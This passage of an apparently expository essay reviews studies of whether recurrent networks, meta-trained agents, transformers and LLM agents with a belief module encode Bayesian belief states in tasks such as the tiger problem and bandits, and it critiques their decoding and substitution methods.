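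A random network has not been trained on odours and rewards, but different histories leave it in different states. With enough units, its activity contains a trace of much of what has happened, and the decoder does the inference from that trace. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, saw the same thing in their untrained networks and suspected a "reservoir effect". The tape recorder described earlier is the extreme case, because a powerful enough decoder could compute the exact posterior from the tape.

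Hennig and colleagues found a better test by looking at how the networks' activity changes over time. In this task, an odour should affect the belief for up to 14 time steps, and a reward for only about 10. The activity in every trained network took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, a difference that a decoder fitted to single moments would have missed. The untrained networks did not show this pattern.

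Hennig and colleagues also varied the size of the networks. Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, but the linear decoder recovered much less of the belief from them. The paper concludes that a network can estimate value without a belief-like representation. This is right if "belief-like" means easy to read with a linear decoder, but the two units may still have encoded the posterior. Beliefs in this task depend mainly on the time since the last odour or reward, so two numbers could encode them along a curve. A linear decoder can map two numbers only onto a flat plane, so it would miss most of such a curve.

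### Near-optimal networks that keep more than the belief

A decoder tests whether the network's hidden state determines the belief. Mikulik and colleagues tested this and also whether the belief determines the hidden state, as it would if the network kept only the belief.

Their networks faced ten prediction tasks, such as predicting tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and four two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps, with newly drawn biases or payoffs. Each network's weights stayed fixed during an episode, so it could learn about the current coin or levers only through its hidden state, which researchers call meta-learning. For a coin, a Bayesian needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails.

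After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agent, and Mikulik and colleagues could compute the Bayesian agent's counts from the hidden state with little error. Computing the hidden state from the counts was less successful. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but might leave a network in two different states, in which case no function of the counts can produce both. Mikulik and colleagues did not find this surprising, since nothing in the training rewards a network for discarding the order.

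Two to four directions, as many as the Bayesian agent has numbers to store, accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in the hidden states after training. They already accounted for 93% to 98% before training, so the low dimension is not evidence that training compressed the history.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used the same two-way comparison on a wider set of tasks, including the tiger problem with hearing accuracies of 80% and 70%. They compared two network designs, each with a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units, through which everything must pass before it can affect the action. In the plain design, rewards train the whole network. In the predictive design, they train only the part that chooses actions, while the recurrent layer and bottleneck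 learn to predict the next observation and reward.

The bottleneck of the predictive design contains the mean and variance of a probability distribution, and a penalty discourages this distribution from changing more than the predictions require. The network therefore has an explicit belief of a sort, but it is over variables learned during training, so the researchers still need a decoder to find the probability that the tiger is on the left.

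In these four tasks, both designs came close to the best possible return. The table gives the mean squared errors of the mappings to and from the bottleneck:

| Task | Belief from plain network | Belief from predictive network | Plain network's state from belief | Predictive network's state from belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.0008 | 0.0031 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.0009 | 0.0030 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
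| Moving tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| Two-armed bandit, fixed payoffs | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.008 |

Kuo and colleagues describe the plain networks as failing to learn the compact belief state. In the tiger tasks, the plain network does encode the belief, but not compactly. The correct belief is at least as easy to read from the plain network as from the predictive one. The plain network does worse only when its state has to be predicted from the belief, because that state, like a lookup table's, also varies with details of the history that make no difference to the belief.

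The bandit shows more clearly that an agent can behave well without encoding the belief faithfully. The belief consists of four counts, the numbers of pulls and wins for each of the two levers. The plain network's bottleneck encodes these counts less accurately than the predictive network's, but the plain network still earns a near-optimal return. An agent only has to choose the right lever, and the same lever is best for many different sets of counts.

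Kuo and colleagues also trained the predictive design without the penalty on its distribution, and found that prediction alone did not produce the compact representations. On a harder bandit, described below, the error in reading the belief from the bottleneck rose from 0.0008 to 0.244. On a bandit whose payoffs change over time, removing the penalty did little harm and improved some scores.

### Does a compact memory help?

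Kuo and colleagues argue that better representations help a network generalise. They trained both designs on a moving-tiger problem, in which the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step and hearing is 70% accurate. They then raised the hearing accuracy to 80% and tested both networks without further training. The predictive network averaged a return of −15.9, which Kuo and colleagues call near-optimal, and the plain network averaged −25.6.

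The gap at 80% may be left over from training, because the plain network was already worse before the test. The moving tiger at 70% was the only tiger task in which the predictive design alone came close to the optimal return.

The other is that this task is a weak test of an agent's beliefs. At 70% accuracy, even an endless series of growls from one side raises the probability that the tiger is there only to about 0.92, because it may have just moved. Opening a door is better than listening only when that probability is above 0.9, which takes at least four growls in a row from one side. A good agent will therefore mostly listen. Episodes in these tasks last 30 to 40 steps. If returns are discounted at 0.95, as in the rest of the study, an agent that only listened would get −15.7 over 30 steps or −17.4 over 40. The predictive network may have done well at 80% mainly because it seldom opened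 a door, and the plain network would have done better if it had never opened one.

The harder bandit is more convincing. It has eleven levers and lasts six steps. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the others pay 1. The eleventh, the "oracle", pays a tenth of the winning lever's number, so a payment of 0.3 means lever 3 is the winner. An agent that pulls the oracle first and then the winning lever five times has an expected return of 22.0. Without the oracle, the best strategy is to try the levers one by one, which has an expected return of 12.4.

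The predictive network learned to use the oracle, but the plain network learned to query it without consistently acting on the answer. The error in reading the belief from the bottleneck was 0.065 for the plain network and 0.0008 for the predictive one. Poor behaviour and a poor encoding of the belief occurred together in this task, where the agent's return depended heavily on one piece of information.

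### Present but unused

An accurate decoder does not show whether the belief influences the network's actions. Suppose an engineer adds to the tiger counter a unit that stores the correct posterior but is not connected to the output. A decoder could read the posterior perfectly from this unit, yet removing the unit would not change the counter's actions.

The plain network in the oracle task shows that something similar can happen without an engineer. The error in reading the belief from its recurrent layer averaged only 0.005, though it varied a good deal between training runs. The error was more than ten times as large at the bottleneck, which is the only input to the part of the network that chooses a lever. The network's memory held most of the oracle's answer, but much of it was lost before the network chose a lever. A researcher who decoded only the recurrent layer would have concluded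 that the network had a good belief, even though it played poorly.

To find out whether a network uses a belief, researchers have to change the belief and watch what the network does. Mikulik and colleagues, and later Kuo and colleagues, do this as part of the two-way comparison. They calculate the correct belief, map it to a network state, replace the network's own state with it, and observe the output. The substituted state contains nothing about the history except what the belief determines, so if the behaviour stays the same, the network did not need any other information about the history.

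In Mikulik and colleagues' study, the substitution sometimes changed the outputs noticeably. They set only a few directions of the hidden state from the belief and replaced the rest with average values, so the outputs may have depended on something in those other directions. In Kuo and colleagues' tiger tasks, the substitution made little difference. On their measure of the change in return, the plain network scored 0.03 at 80% accuracy and the predictive network 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the plain network in the oracle task. The plain tiger network's extra information about the history therefore seems to have had little effect on its actions.

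This is good evidence that the belief is enough to produce the output, but both studies inserted the correct belief. A stronger test would insert a false one. After two growls from the left, we could give the network the state that belongs to two growls from the right. If it uses the encoded belief, it should open the left door, even though the tiger is probably behind it. We could also insert a false lead of one and see whether the next growl changes the network's state as Bayes' rule requires. Both studies compared outputs along recorded histories, so their substitutions test the output rule more than the update rule.

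### Beliefs about what matters for reward

The belief state includes every hidden variable in the model, but an optimal agent can ignore those that don't affect its rewards, such as the tiger's age. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether trained networks ignore such variables.

Lambrechts and colleagues trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning, in which the network learns to estimate the value of each action and the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. In one task, a T-shaped maze, the agent sees a sign at the start that shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a corridor 50 or 100 cells long. Finding the treasure earns a reward of 4. In another task, the agent has to climb a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude.

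One study estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the belief, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other, rather than fitting a decoder for the belief. This rose with the return during training. In the 50-cell maze, the correlation between the two was 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return. In the other tasks, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60.

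A further experiment added variables that wandered at random and had no effect on rewards, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the network came to hold more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. Both trends continued long after the network had reached the optimal policy in the maze.

The fall in information about the irrelevant variables is more revealing than the rise. A system that simply recorded its whole history would have as much mutual information with the belief as possible, so high mutual information does not show that a network has picked out what matters. But such a system would never lose information about the irrelevant variables, as the networks did. The networks did not discard all of it, and with four irrelevant variables they still held more information about the irrelevant part of the belief than about the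 relevant part, because the irrelevant part contained much more information.

If the agent can see when it has reached the end of the corridor, it needs only one bit of memory to act optimally. It remembers "up" or "down", walks until the corridor ends, and turns. The 5-bit threshold, which Lambrechts and colleagues interpret as the minimum an optimal policy needs, is therefore too high in this case. The networks held about 6.5 bits, close to the 6.67 needed to specify both the direction of the treasure and the agent's exact position.

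The training method explains the difference. With a discount factor of 0.98, a treasure 50 steps away is worth 1.46 now and one 10 steps away is worth 3.27. A network that estimates these values has to track the distance walked, even though that distance doesn't affect the next move. Q-learning therefore encourages a network to represent an information state, which determines expected rewards, when its policy could work with less information. Lambrechts and colleagues say that estimating these values generally requires a richer summary than acting optimally does. Networks trained with Q-learning are therefore a poor guide to the minimum an optimal agent must remember.

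### Networks that only predict

A network trained to predict observations has no reward signal that determines what it can leave out. To predict the sound and pitch of each growl, for example, it would have to track the tiger's age as well as its side. We should therefore expect such networks to encode more of the belief state than networks trained to act.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The sequences came from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. The researchers found evidence that the transformers carry out a partial form of Bayesian updating, constrained by their architecture.

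A recurrent network can apply Bayes' rule one observation at a time, using its previous belief. A transformer processes the whole sequence in parallel, and its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions by adding weighted contributions. When the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step and is heard with 85% accuracy, one growl from the left raises the probability of "left" by 0.35, from 0.5 to 0.85. One step later, the tiger may have moved, so that growl alone would leave the probability 0.28 above one half. If a second growl comes from the left, Bayes' rule gives 0.953, but adding the two separate effects gives $0.5 + 0.28 + 0.35 = 1.13$, which is not a probability. A mechanism that adds contributions must therefore depart from the exact update or leave something for later layers to correct.

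Piotrowski and colleagues modified the equations for optimal prediction to account for this constraint. They could then use the equations to predict in detail how the attention heads would weight earlier positions and how the internal representations would be arranged geometrically. This is stronger evidence than a successful decoder, because it concerns how the network computes its representations as well as what someone can read from them. But these transformers choose no actions, so the study can't show whether an agent would act on such beliefs.

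### Language models with a belief module

A designer can supply a belief instead of relying on one to emerge. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) does this for agents built on large language models. Such an agent normally chooses each action after reading a growing log of its actions and observations. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that this leads to characteristic mistakes when information is incomplete, such as committing too early or becoming certain after a single informative observation.

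The engine is a separate program that applies Bayes' rule to a POMDP model and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities, not the log. These probabilities are an explicit belief in the full sense, and an operator can inspect them at every step.

The guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that the POMDP is finite, that the engine has the transition and observation probabilities, and that the language model does not see the raw history. Under these assumptions, Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the combined agent's actions depend on the history only through the belief state, and say that it inherits the optimality guarantees of classical POMDP theory. But that theory guarantees only that some rule from beliefs to actions is optimal, and the language model may follow a different one. If the model opened the left door at every belief, the agent's actions would still depend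 on the history only through the belief state, but its value in the standard tiger problem would be −900.

They also claim that, on the histories it can produce, any optimal policy must be a function of the belief. This is too strong because when two actions are equally good, an optimal policy can choose either one at the same belief, as the agent that switches ears does. A language model that acts differently after two histories with the same posterior is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

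Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine on the tiger problem and on planning an attack on a computer network. They compared it with four other ways of using a language model and with two standard POMDP planners. They report that on both tasks the engine improved the agent's return, the accuracy of its probabilities and the consistency of its decisions. The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, because the engine computes the probabilities exactly from a supplied model.

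It is harder to tell whether the gain in return comes from having an explicit belief or just from having a better memory. Chattopadhayay and Halder included a comparison agent that tracks its uncertainty in ordinary language, to test whether the belief has to be probabilistic. But this agent's belief is in words instead of numbers, and the language model has to work it out, whereas their own agent receives its belief from a program that makes no mistakes. If the comparison agent does worse, either difference could be responsible.

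A cleaner comparison for the tiger problem would have a program count the growls and give the language model the summary "two more from the left than from the right". This summary contains no probabilities but has the same information as the posterior and is just as reliable. If the language model played as well with the summary as with "97% left", the benefit would come from the information and not from its probabilistic form. If it played better with "97% left", explicit probabilities would have helped it choose, perhaps because it could compare them directly with the penalty and the reward.

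Hiding the log also makes errors in the engine's model harder to detect. If the engine overestimates the accuracy of the agent's hearing, its posterior will be overconfident, like that of the Bayesian updater in the 60% house. A language model with access to the log might detect the error because the growls contradict one another more often than the engine's model predicts, but it couldn't do so from the posterior alone.
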